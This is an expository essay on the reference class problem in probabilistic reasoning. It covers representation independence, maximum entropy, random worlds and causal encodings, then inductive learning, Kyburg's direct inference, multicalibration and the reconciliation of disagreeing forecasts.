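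Adding an unrelated predicate such as "tall" to the language still changes nothing, but problems arise when new words split some possibilities more than others.

### What independence of language would require

Halpern and Koller asked whether any method could avoid this. They treat a representation as a set of possible states, such as {colourful, colourless}. A translation maps each set of states in one representation to a set of states in another and preserves "or" and "not". A translation is *faithful* if it neither adds nor removes logical implications, meaning that one set lies inside another exactly when the first set's translation lies inside the second's. A method is *representation independent* if, for every faithful translation, it draws a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base.

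Translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful. So is translating "flying bird" as "bird that flies", provided we first drop the impossible state of being a flying bird but not a bird.

They prove that a representation-independent method can infer almost nothing from a knowledge base that consists of certainties. The method can give probability 1 to a statement that the knowledge base implies and probability 0 to one that the knowledge base contradicts. For any other statement, the method can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

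We can see why from the colour example:

1. Suppose that an agent who knows nothing concludes that an object is colourful with a probability of at least 0.1.
2. Take a richer language with eleven exclusive shades, plus "colourless". Translate "colourful" as "red", and "colourless" as "any other shade, or colourless". This translation is faithful, so the probability of red must also be at least 0.1.
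3. The same argument works for each of the other ten shades.
4. The eleven probabilities then add up to at least 1.1, which is impossible.

For any lower bound above 0, we can find enough shades to produce the contradiction. An upper bound below 1 fails too, because it puts a lower bound above 0 on "colourless". Bacchus and colleagues point out that replacing exact degrees of belief with intervals therefore does not solve the problem, although many people have blamed it on single numbers being too precise.

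In 1961, the philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to defend a method of inductive inference by a criterion much like this one, but a commentator noticed that the method failed it. Salmon proposed a modified method two years later, but Halpern and Koller's results imply that it also fails their version of the criterion.

In 1995, Halpern and Koller claimed a stronger theorem, that for every knowledge base, a representation-independent method that meets a weak condition about irrelevance can do little more than deduction. Bacchus and colleagues relied on this theorem in 1996 when they wrote that essentially no interesting method can be representation independent. Manfred Jaeger then showed that the theorem fails for knowledge bases that contain probabilities. The exceptions are unattractive, though. One method turns "the probability is at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise yields only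 what follows logically. Halpern and Koller were still able to prove that no representation-independent method treats statements with no vocabulary in common as independent by default. Ignoring irrelevant facts depends on such an assumption, so the claim by Bacchus and colleagues still holds for practical purposes.

### Which changes of language matter

The theorem proves more than critics of random worlds would want. The doctor is certain that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. A representation-independent method could therefore conclude nothing definite about whether Eric has hepatitis, and direct inference would be impossible.

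A faithful translation can change even this answer. In the example with five jaundiced patients, four of whom have hepatitis, there were 25 worlds, and Eric had hepatitis in 20 of them, which gives a degree of belief of 0.8. Suppose we add the statement "Eric has hepatitis B", which can be true only if he has hepatitis. Each of the 20 worlds then splits into two, the other five do not split, and the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis rises to 40/45, or about 0.89. If we instead introduce "has hepatitis B" as a property that any patient with hepatitis may have, the answer stays at 0.8, because every world has four patients with hepatitis and so splits into 16.

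Only the first change singles Eric out, and a doctor who wanted to record types of hepatitis would make the second. It therefore seems wrong to require a method to give the same answers under every faithful translation. Halpern and Koller agree that some faithful translations are unreasonable. They would allow us to refine "colourful" into three colours, but not to translate "red" as "sparrow". But they doubt that a better definition of an allowed translation would avoid their results, since their proofs use very natural translations and worked for every definition they tried.

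Instead, they show how to keep conclusions the same under a chosen class of translations. The agent starts with a set of prior distributions and updates each of them on the knowledge base. A translation leaves the conclusions unchanged exactly when the starting set in one language corresponds to the starting set in the other. Maximum entropy starts from a single prior that weights all states equally, so its conclusions stay the same under translations that split every state into the same number of parts, but can change under the ones that caused the trouble with white.

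One of their constructions keeps the assumption of independence and gives up the equal weights. Suppose the language has one group of words for colours and another for sizes. The agent starts with the set of all probability distributions in which colour and size are independent. We can then divide the colours as finely as we like without changing any conclusion, and the agent still ignores size when reasoning about colour. An agent who knows nothing has no definite degree of belief that an object is white, which seems acceptable, since neither 1/2 nor 1/3 was justified. But the construction still depends on sorting the words into groups. "Bird" and "flies" can go in separate groups, while "bird" and "flying bird" cannot, because being a flying bird implies being a bird.

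Bacchus and colleagues suggest starting from the questions instead and finding which answers stay the same under reasonable changes of language. They expect Tweety's 1/2 to be one of these. They take the shift in Opus's value as a sign that the knowledge base contains too little information to justify any single value. On this view, the method's fault is that it doesn't distinguish Opus's 1/2 from Tweety's.

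### Is the vocabulary a kind of evidence?

Another defence is that answers do depend on the language but that this is not a fault. Machine learning researchers have long known that no program can generalize from data without some bias towards certain hypotheses. Bacchus and colleagues think the choice of predicates may play the same role. An agent whose language has separate words for white, red and blue divides the world into three colours, and the equal weights reflect that.

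Halpern and Koller take this defence seriously but give a case where it looks wrong. One robot has sensors for temperature and motion, and another has sensors for colour and distance. Each has a vocabulary that suits its sensors, and both can express how far away a certain tree is. Before either has observed anything, it is hard to see why their beliefs about the distance should differ. The defence also implies that if they swapped sensors, they would have to swap beliefs, even though neither had observed anything.

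I think the defence confuses how useful a distinction is with how common each kind is. A vocabulary does contain information about which distinctions matter to us. But doctors have many words for diseases and few for good health because diseases need different treatments, not because most people are ill. If we gave each kind in the doctors' dictionary the same weight, we would conclude that illness is common.

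A more formal defence starts from principles that a method of inference should satisfy. According to Halpern and Koller, Paris and Vencovská proved in 1990 that maximum entropy is the only method that selects a single distribution and satisfies a short list of principles. The list includes these three:

- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- Adding a statement in a separate vocabulary leaves the other conclusions unchanged.
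- If we know only how common two properties are within a class, we treat them as independent within that class.

Because counting worlds leads to maximum entropy when all predicates are one-place, the result also supports random worlds.

The principles do exclude plausible rivals. Suppose we know only that the probability of rain is at most 0.3. One rival method averages all the distributions that fit, which gives 0.15. If we add the unrelated word "windy", it averages distributions over four states instead of two, and the probability of rain rises to about 0.19. Maximum entropy gives 0.3 in both cases. It is therefore less sensitive to language than some alternatives, which matters for the comparison with reference classes.

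But the theorem does not answer the colour example, because it assumes that the states are already fixed. The relabelling principle makes white, red and blue interchangeable once the language lists them as the three possibilities, but it gives no reason to list them that way. Paris also proved that the results of any method that selects a single distribution can change when we divide one statement into finer ones. Anyone who wants one number for every statement therefore has to accept some dependence on language, and the principles support a method only for people who accept that dependence.

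The same holds for Jon Williamson's objective Bayesianism. It requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability, to fit the known frequencies and otherwise to be as even as possible over the basic possibilities that the agent's language can express. Williamson justifies the evenness as caution about the worst-case loss. But the cautious degree of belief depends on the bet. The cautious degree of belief that an object is white is 1/2 if the bet is on whether it is white, but 1/3 if the bet is on which of three colours it has. An agent who faces both bets cannot hold both values, so caution alone does not determine which language the agent should use.

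### Causes and the Yale shooting problem

The choice of language has its clearest effects when the agent reasons about causes. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a device with three entrances and three exits. The first entrance leads to two of the exits, and the second and third entrances both lead only to the remaining exit. If we consider the four possible paths equally likely, the probability that the ball used the first entrance is 1/2, because that entrance leads to two exits. But someone who drops a ball in without looking should assign probability 1/3 to each entrance.

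Janzing adds that equal weights for the paths are not always a mistake. If we don't know how the device works, and someone tells us only that the ball took one of four paths, we have no reason to prefer any of them. The list of possibilities is the same when we do know how the device works, and only our knowledge of cause and effect differs. A knowledge base that contains just the list therefore leaves out something relevant.

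The best-known example of this kind is *Pearl's puzzle*. Anna, Ben and Carl each receive an invitation to a party. Anna and Ben decide independently, but Carl phones the host first and stays at home if both are coming. If we start by treating the eight combinations of guests as equally likely and then remove the one in which all three come, Anna comes in three of the remaining seven. The probability that she comes has dropped from 1/2 to 3/7 because of a fact about Carl's behaviour. Worse, it is now 1/3 if Ben comes and 1/2 if he does not, although neither knows what the other will do.

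Daniel Hunter defended maximum entropy as a rule for changing degrees of belief in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, a 1985 paper cited here as Hunter (2013). Later in the 1980s he discussed this puzzle and offered a repair. According to *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013), he proposed expressing causal knowledge through counterfactuals, which state what the effect would be for each possible state of its causes.

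In the new language, a world specifies whether Anna comes, whether Ben comes, and what Carl would do in each of the four situations that their decisions could create. Carl must stay at home in one of the four and can do either thing in the other three, so he has 2³ = 8 possible plans. With the four combinations for Anna and Ben, there are 32 worlds. Anna comes in 16 of them, 8 with Ben and 8 without him, and Carl comes in 12. All worlds still have equal weight, but Carl's later options no longer give one of Anna's decisions more worlds than the other. We get the same result by spreading probability evenly over the causes and then, for each state of the causes, over the possible effects. Janzing justifies this order by assuming that separate mechanisms produce the cause and the effect, but finds it hard to extend to every network of causes.

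The example that caused the most trouble for default reasoning is Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott's *Yale shooting problem*. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a living person. *Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* (2013) addresses what we should believe in such a case about whether the victim is alive afterwards. The obvious rules are that loaded guns typically stay loaded, living people typically stay alive, and people shot with a loaded gun typically die. We expect the victim to die, but in another history the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives.

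If we write the rules directly in this form, the history in which the victim dies breaks the rule that living people stay alive, and the history in which the victim survives breaks the rule that guns stay loaded. The maximum-entropy system gives both violations a penalty of 1, so it favors neither history. Random worlds gives a degree of belief close to one half that the victim dies if the rules share a tolerance, but if they have separate tolerances it gives no degree of belief.

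*Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory* (2013) resolves the tie by applying rules in order of time. The rule about guns concerns the earlier moment, so we first conclude that the gun is still loaded and then that the victim dies. We can also rewrite the rules. *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction* (2013) observes that the problem does not arise if the rules about being alive cover separate cases. If we write that living people typically stay alive *unless someone shoots them with a loaded gun*, the victim's death breaks no rule, but the gun becoming unloaded still does.

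Bacchus and colleagues report that their encoding, which is related to Hunter's, gives sensible answers for the Yale shooting problem and for both prediction and explanation. It can also express the information in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which variables directly influence others, with probabilities attached. They conclude that when a representation gives odd answers, it often leaves out some subtle aspect of the subject.

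Causal examples are the best evidence that the choice of language contains information, because in them we can say what the information is. Only the second description of the party can express that Carl reacts to Anna and Ben but they do not react to him. But in each of these cases, people noticed that the encoding was wrong because they already knew the right answer. A doctor who uses the method to find out something new cannot check the encoding this way.

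### A problem for every kind of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek denies that any of this is peculiar to one method. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that each of the main interpretations of probability has its own version of the reference class problem:

- If probabilities are frequencies, they depend on the class, as Venn said.
- On Laplace's classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. The colour example is a problem of this kind.
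- On the logical interpretation, which Carnap developed, it depends on the evidence and on the language.
- If probabilities are propensities, the tendencies of a set-up to produce certain results, they depend on which features of the situation count as part of the set-up.
- If probabilities are personal degrees of belief, an agent may hold any values that obey the axioms, and no class is needed. But an account this permissive does not help anyone decide what to believe. Once we require degrees of belief to follow frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

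Hájek calls the versions of the interpretations of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory theories", because they leave it unclear why probability should guide our decisions. The dilemma is convincing and closely fits Halpern and Koller's result, since in both cases we can remove the dependence on a reference class or a language only by giving up nearly all the conclusions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees with Hájek that switching between interpretations does not solve the problem. It holds that we need to know which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief.

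Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion, whereas textbooks usually start with the probability of a single statement and define the probability of *A* given *B* as P(*A* and *B*)/P(*B*). On his proposal, John Smith has no single probability of living another ten years. He has one probability given that he is fifty, another given that he has consumption, and so on, and these no longer compete. Hájek thinks this dissolves the question of what John Smith's real probability is, but he concedes that it leaves open which of the conditional probabilities to rely on.

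For an agent who needs one number, that remaining question is the whole difficulty. The doctor knows that the probability of hepatitis is 0.8 given jaundice and 0.3 given jaundice in a child, and must still decide how to treat Eric. The doctor can condition on everything they know, as random worlds does by always making degrees of belief relative to the whole knowledge base. But the colour example shows that these degrees of belief are also relative to the language. If we included the language in the condition, 1/2 and 1/3 would be compatible, as John Smith's two probabilities are, but a person betting on the colour would still have to choose between them.

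Having many predictions to make eases the problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large number of individuals, though they cannot solve it for any one individual. With a single case, the agent can at least work out the probability in each vocabulary that seems reasonable. A bet that Opus is a bird is worth taking if its expected payoff is positive at both 1/2 and 2/3. If it is positive only at 2/3, the decision depends on the choice of vocabulary, and the agent would do better to find out how common birds are.

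## Where the statistics come from: learning from samples of overlapping classes

All the positions described so far start from statistics that the agent already has, but nobody has counted all birds or all patients with jaundice. To find out how common birds are, or how many of them fly, we have to look at a sample and generalize. Bacchus and colleagues say that in practice a figure such as "90% of birds fly" enters a knowledge base because someone inspected a sample, presumably a large one, and assumed that it was typical. They admit that the random-worlds method does not by itself support this assumption.

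### Nine birds out of ten

Suppose we have watched ten birds, and nine of them flew. Tweety is an eleventh bird. Each of the eleven either flies or does not, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible arrangements, and random worlds gives them equal weight. Our observations leave only two arrangements, one in which Tweety flies and one in which she does not. The degree of belief that she flies is therefore 1/2, the same as before we saw any birds.

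A larger sample does not help. Even if 90% of a million sampled birds fly, the degree of belief that a bird outside the sample flies is still 1/2, because any arrangement of fliers and non-fliers in the sample is compatible with every arrangement outside it. Weighting all arrangements equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin decided, separately for each bird, whether it can fly. The sample is then no evidence about other birds, just as nine heads in ten tosses are no evidence about the next toss of a coin that we are certain is fair.

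Rudolf Carnap, whose version of the method had the same fault, compared dividing the probability equally among the arrangements with another way of dividing it. The second way divides the probability equally among the possible numbers of flying birds, and then divides each number's share among the arrangements with that number. With eleven birds, there are twelve possible numbers, from 0 to 11, and each gets 1/12.

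- If Tweety flies, ten of the eleven birds fly. There are 11 such arrangements, so each has probability 1/12 × 1/11 = 1/132.
- If Tweety does not fly, nine of the eleven birds fly. There are 55 such arrangements, so each has probability 1/12 × 1/55 = 1/660.

Tweety is therefore five times as likely to fly as not, which gives a degree of belief of 5/6 that she flies. In general, after *s* successes in *t* trials, this way of spreading probability gives (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2), here 10/12. If 90 birds in 100 fly, it gives 91/102, or about 0.89.

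In 1952 Carnap covered both answers with one formula, (*s* + λ/*k*)/(*t* + λ), where *k* is the number of kinds that the language distinguishes. The higher λ is, the more observations it takes to move an agent away from the starting value of 1/*k*. For birds that fly or do not, a λ of 2 gives 10/12, and as λ grows without limit the answer approaches the 1/2 of random worlds. Logic does not determine λ. The answer also depends on the language. If we divide flightless birds into runners and swimmers and again weight the possible combinations of numbers equally, Tweety's 10/12 becomes 10/13. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, objects to such systems because somebody has to choose both the numbers and the language.

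Bacchus and colleagues also describe a variant of their method that learns, called *random propensities*. It assumes that birds have some propensity to fly, a number from 0 to 1, and that all values are equally likely at the start. Each flying bird we see makes the higher values more likely. The variant keeps direct inference, specificity and the ability to ignore irrelevant facts, but it learns from any set of individuals, representative or not. From the statement that all giraffes are tall, an agent would conclude that nearly everything is tall, because a single propensity for tallness covers giraffes and mice alike. It is very unlikely that every giraffe would be tall unless that propensity were close to 1. After ten tall giraffes, the formula above gives a degree of belief of 11/12 that the next mouse is tall.

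The agent should learn a lot about giraffes and little about mice from a sample of giraffes. Bacchus and colleagues hoped that a better representation would capture this, as one had solved their problems with causes. They also considered letting the knowledge base contain degrees of belief, such as a degree of at least 0.9 that about 20% of animals are tall. An agent could then rely on a sample without committing to it, and could learn from later evidence that the sample was biased. But someone would still have to decide which samples to treat this way.

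That decision is a reference class problem. Suppose the Mets have won 60 of their last 100 games, and a Bayesian wants to update on this record before the next game. The Bayesian must decide whether to count all the games or only home games with Dwight Gooden pitching. Loui remarks that Bayesians may have answers to such questions, but that in answering them they are choosing a reference class.

### From a sample to its population

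Early in the twentieth century, statisticians called reasoning from a sample to its population *inverse inference*. They distrusted it because Bayes' theorem requires a prior probability for each possible population. Kyburg had argued since 1959 that direct inference is all we need if we treat the sample itself as the individual. Suppose 900 birds in a sample of 1,000 fly.

1. Whatever proportion of all birds fly, about 95% or more of all sets of 1,000 birds have a proportion within 0.03 of it. This is a fact about sets and needs no prior.
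2. Our sample is one of these sets. If we know nothing that makes it unusual, the probability that its proportion is within 0.03 of the true one is about 0.95 or more.
3. We know that the sample's proportion is 0.9. The sample is therefore close to the population exactly if between 87% and 93% of all birds fly, and Kyburg's theory gives equivalent statements the same probability.
4. If 0.95 is enough for practical certainty, we accept that between 87% and 93% of birds fly.

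We can now use the accepted statement like any other statistic, and by direct inference the probability that Tweety flies is [0.87, 0.93]. If we have seen only ten birds and nine of them flew, the same reasoning gives a range from about 0.55 to almost 1. Ginsberg uses a rougher version of this argument to get ranges from trial counts, and Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, compares Ginsberg's "gullibility" with the level of probability at which we accept a statement.

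The chosen level also limits the bets that we should make later. Kyburg's example is a coin that we are 99% sure lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. A coin in that range gives twelve heads in a row less than once in 2,500 attempts. We still should not bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 against twelve heads in a row, because there is a 1% chance that the coin is outside that range.

Bayesians reply that Kyburg's argument contains an unnoticed prior. Kyburg's example is a quantity whose measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. One measurement gives 10. Since 68% of measurements fall within 1 of the mean, direct inference gives a probability of 0.68 that the mean lies between 9 and 11. A Bayesian gets the same figure from a prior that makes all intervals of equal length equally probable, and infers that Kyburg has assumed this prior. Kyburg answers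 that his calculation does not need a prior. It does assume that the measurements are normally distributed, but evidence could show that to be false, whereas a personal prior can be mistaken only if it is incoherent.

Kyburg seems right that the calculation contains no prior, but it does depend on our not knowing anything that makes the sample unusual. Suppose that one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest are fair. We pick a coin at random, and it lands heads ten times in a row. If we considered only the tosses, we would accept with 95% confidence that the coin lands heads at least 69% of the time, and so must have two heads. In fact the probability of this is only

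0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,024) ≈ 0.51.

Kyburg's rule for compound experiments also gives this figure, because the mix of coins is a known frequency. So Kyburg and the Bayesian agree when there are statistics about populations of the relevant kind. When there are none, the Bayesian has to choose a prior and Kyburg has to assume the sample is typical.

Bayesians also argue that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that this happens when two people both consider the order of the observations irrelevant and neither has an extreme opinion. An agent who is certain that the observations are independent, with a fixed chance for each, learns nothing from them, and random worlds puts an agent in this position about birds. Kyburg's main objection is that we cannot postpone decisions until the evidence accumulates. After nine successes in ten trials,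 Carnap's formula gives 0.83 if λ is 2 and 0.504 if λ is 1,000. However much evidence there is, we can find a λ high enough to keep the result close to 1/2.

### Fitting every class at once

The formulas for combining the statistics of two classes, such as heavy smokers and people with high cholesterol, require an assumption about people like Fred who belong to both. An agent with individual records can instead look for predictions that fit the records in many overlapping classes at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this requirement as *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which could be right on average but far too low for the members who are well able to repay.

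A *predictor* gives every individual a number from 0 to 1. Leaving out some technical allowances for small groups, the definitions are:

- A predictor is *accurate in expectation* on a class if its average prediction there is within some tolerance α of the actual rate.
- It is *calibrated* on a class if, for every number *v*, the actual rate among the members who receive the prediction *v* is within α of *v*.
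- It is *multicalibrated* on a collection of classes if it is calibrated on every class in the collection.

The collection can be very large. It might contain every class that we can define with four attributes, as long as the class makes up at least a certain share of the population.

To find such a predictor, we start with any predictions and correct them wherever they fail. Suppose there are records for 20,000 people with high cholesterol, of whom 15% get heart disease, and for 20,000 heavy smokers, of whom 9% do. Of these people, 4,000 belong to both classes. We start by predicting 5% for everyone and set a tolerance of one percentage point.

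1. For people with high cholesterol, the average prediction is 5% and the actual rate is 15%. We add 10 points to each of their predictions.
2. Among the heavy smokers, 4,000 people now have a prediction of 15% and 16,000 have 5%, for an average of 7%. The actual rate is 9%, so we add 2 points to each. Fred is now at 17%.
3. The average for people with high cholesterol is now 15.4%, which is within the tolerance. The predictor is accurate in expectation on both classes.
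4. Calibration also requires us to check the smokers who share a prediction. Those at 17% are the 4,000 people in both classes. If 25% of them actually get heart disease, we raise their predictions to 25%.
5. The remaining smokers must then have a rate of 5%, and the remaining people with high cholesterol a rate of 12.5%. We correct their predictions from 7% and 15%, and every check now succeeds.

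In this example the procedure found the rate for people like Fred even though nobody had listed "heavy smokers with high cholesterol" as a class, but this does not always happen. Morgan is a Republican and a banker, and 20% of each group are pacifists. A predictor that gives everybody 20% is perfectly calibrated on Republicans and on bankers. Unless Republican bankers are also a class in the collection, multicalibration allows a prediction of 20% for Morgan even if every Republican banker is a pacifist. The choice of classes therefore still matters, although we can now choose a great many of them without ranking them.

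Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrections eventually stop, because each one reduces the total squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. The number of records required grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from a thousand classes to a million roughly doubles it. Multicalibration also sacrifices little accuracy. We can start from any existing model's predictions, and if the corrections change them substantially, the result is more accurate. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because their general algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as some power of that number.

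All these guarantees concern groups. If the collection included every one-member class, the predictor would have to be right about each person, but nobody can estimate a rate from a single case. The guarantees also depend on the quality of the records. If the records contain no attribute that separates people who can repay a loan from those who cannot, a predictor can treat them all alike and still pass every check.

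### Two accurate models that disagree about Alice

Two predictors can fit the same records equally well and still differ about many individuals. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, treat this as closely related to the reference class problem. Whether an insurer is choosing between two reference classes for Alice or between two equally accurate models of her risk of dying within a year, the data do not determine a single probability for her. But Roth et al. prove that if two such models disagree about many people, we can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them.

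Suppose two models predict the risk of a disease for 10,000 patients, and we count a difference of more than 10 percentage points as a disagreement. They disagree about 2,000 patients. For 1,200 of these, the first model gives 30% and the second 10%. For the other 800, the second model's prediction is higher. The 1,200 patients form a reference class that nobody would have thought of in advance, and it is large enough to check. If 24% of them have the disease, the second model is off by 14 points. We add 14 points to its predictions for these patients, which leaves the two models 6 points apart. We then do the same for the other 800.

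The proof generalizes this example. If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of the population, one model's predictions are the higher ones for at least half of that share. The models' averages for this group differ by at least ε, so wherever the actual rate lies, at least one average is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting it reduces that model's average squared error by the size of the group times the square of the gap, which is at least

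(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Squared error cannot fall below 0, so after a limited number of corrections the models disagree about less than a fraction α of the population. The corrected models may fall outside the family the originals came from, such as decision trees of a certain depth. According to Roth and colleagues, equally accurate but conflicting models arise in practice because people search only within such families.

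The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts the records contain about each person. Whether it is remarkably small, as Roth and colleagues call it, depends on α. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, it is 1/α² times the data needed to estimate the rate in a single class that makes up a share α of the population. That factor is 400 if we accept that the two models disagree about 5% of people, and 10,000 if we accept 1%. The records must also be ones that neither model learned from, and a fair sample of the people we care about, which is Kyburg's assumption about typical samples again.

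Forecasters can agree on a probability and still be wrong. Perhaps it rains each day with probability 1/2, or perhaps God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's probability is 0 or 1. No weather record could distinguish these possibilities. Two forecasters who both say 1/2 every day have no disagreement to resolve, but a third who predicted the rainy days would show that both were wrong.

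Roth and colleagues also consider a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% about whom the models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help him, but they reply that people in his position are rare enough to be given special treatment, such as referring his case to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours him. This is sensible for a parole board or an insurer with thousands of cases. But a rule for handling Kasey's case doesn't determine what to believe about him, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they have not resolved the reference class problem.

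### Which classes should count

These methods take the collection of classes, or the models, as given. Accuracy is not the only consideration in choosing them, because a class defined by race can have perfectly reliable statistics and still be the wrong one to use. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), which applies the reconciliation procedure to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people, gives the example of a woman at a club who took the historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant, going by the race of the club's attendants. Clothing would have been a better guide, since the attendants wore uniforms and the guests wore dinner dress.

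Recent work in machine learning also searches for reference classes. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) defines *reference class learning* as using a sample of cases to find a class, from a permitted family, that contains a particular individual and in which nearly everyone has the property in question. The paper addresses the broader problem of finding the class containing the individual in which some simple rule predicts best, because different populations may have different risk factors.

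Like Kyburg's strength rule, this approach favours classes that give definite answers, so it can miss conflicts between them. Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. An algorithm searching for a class of pacifists would find the Quakers, nearly all of whom are pacifists, while one searching for a class of non-pacifists would find the Republicans, nearly none of whom are. Each search would succeed, so someone who ran only one would not learn of the conflict.

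*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this view, every probability is the output of a method that reduces a situation to a few features and turns these into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Other doctors might have used other features, and she had no true individual risk that any of them could get wrong. The aim is to be calibrated on the sets that matter to us, and we choose those sets.

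Höltgen cares about calibration for a practical reason. He calls predictions calibrated on a finite set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients with policies of $10,000 each, and its predicted chances of death for the year add up to 30. If 30 clients die, the insurer pays the expected $300,000, whichever clients they are. More generally, if our predictions are calibrated on every set of outcomes that are worth the same to us, the total expected value of our decisions equals the total value we actually receive.

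This partly answers the question of which classes to use, because the sets that matter are those in which the stakes are equal. But the answer suits Venn's insurance office better than the consumptive Englishman, who is deciding on only one trip to Madeira.
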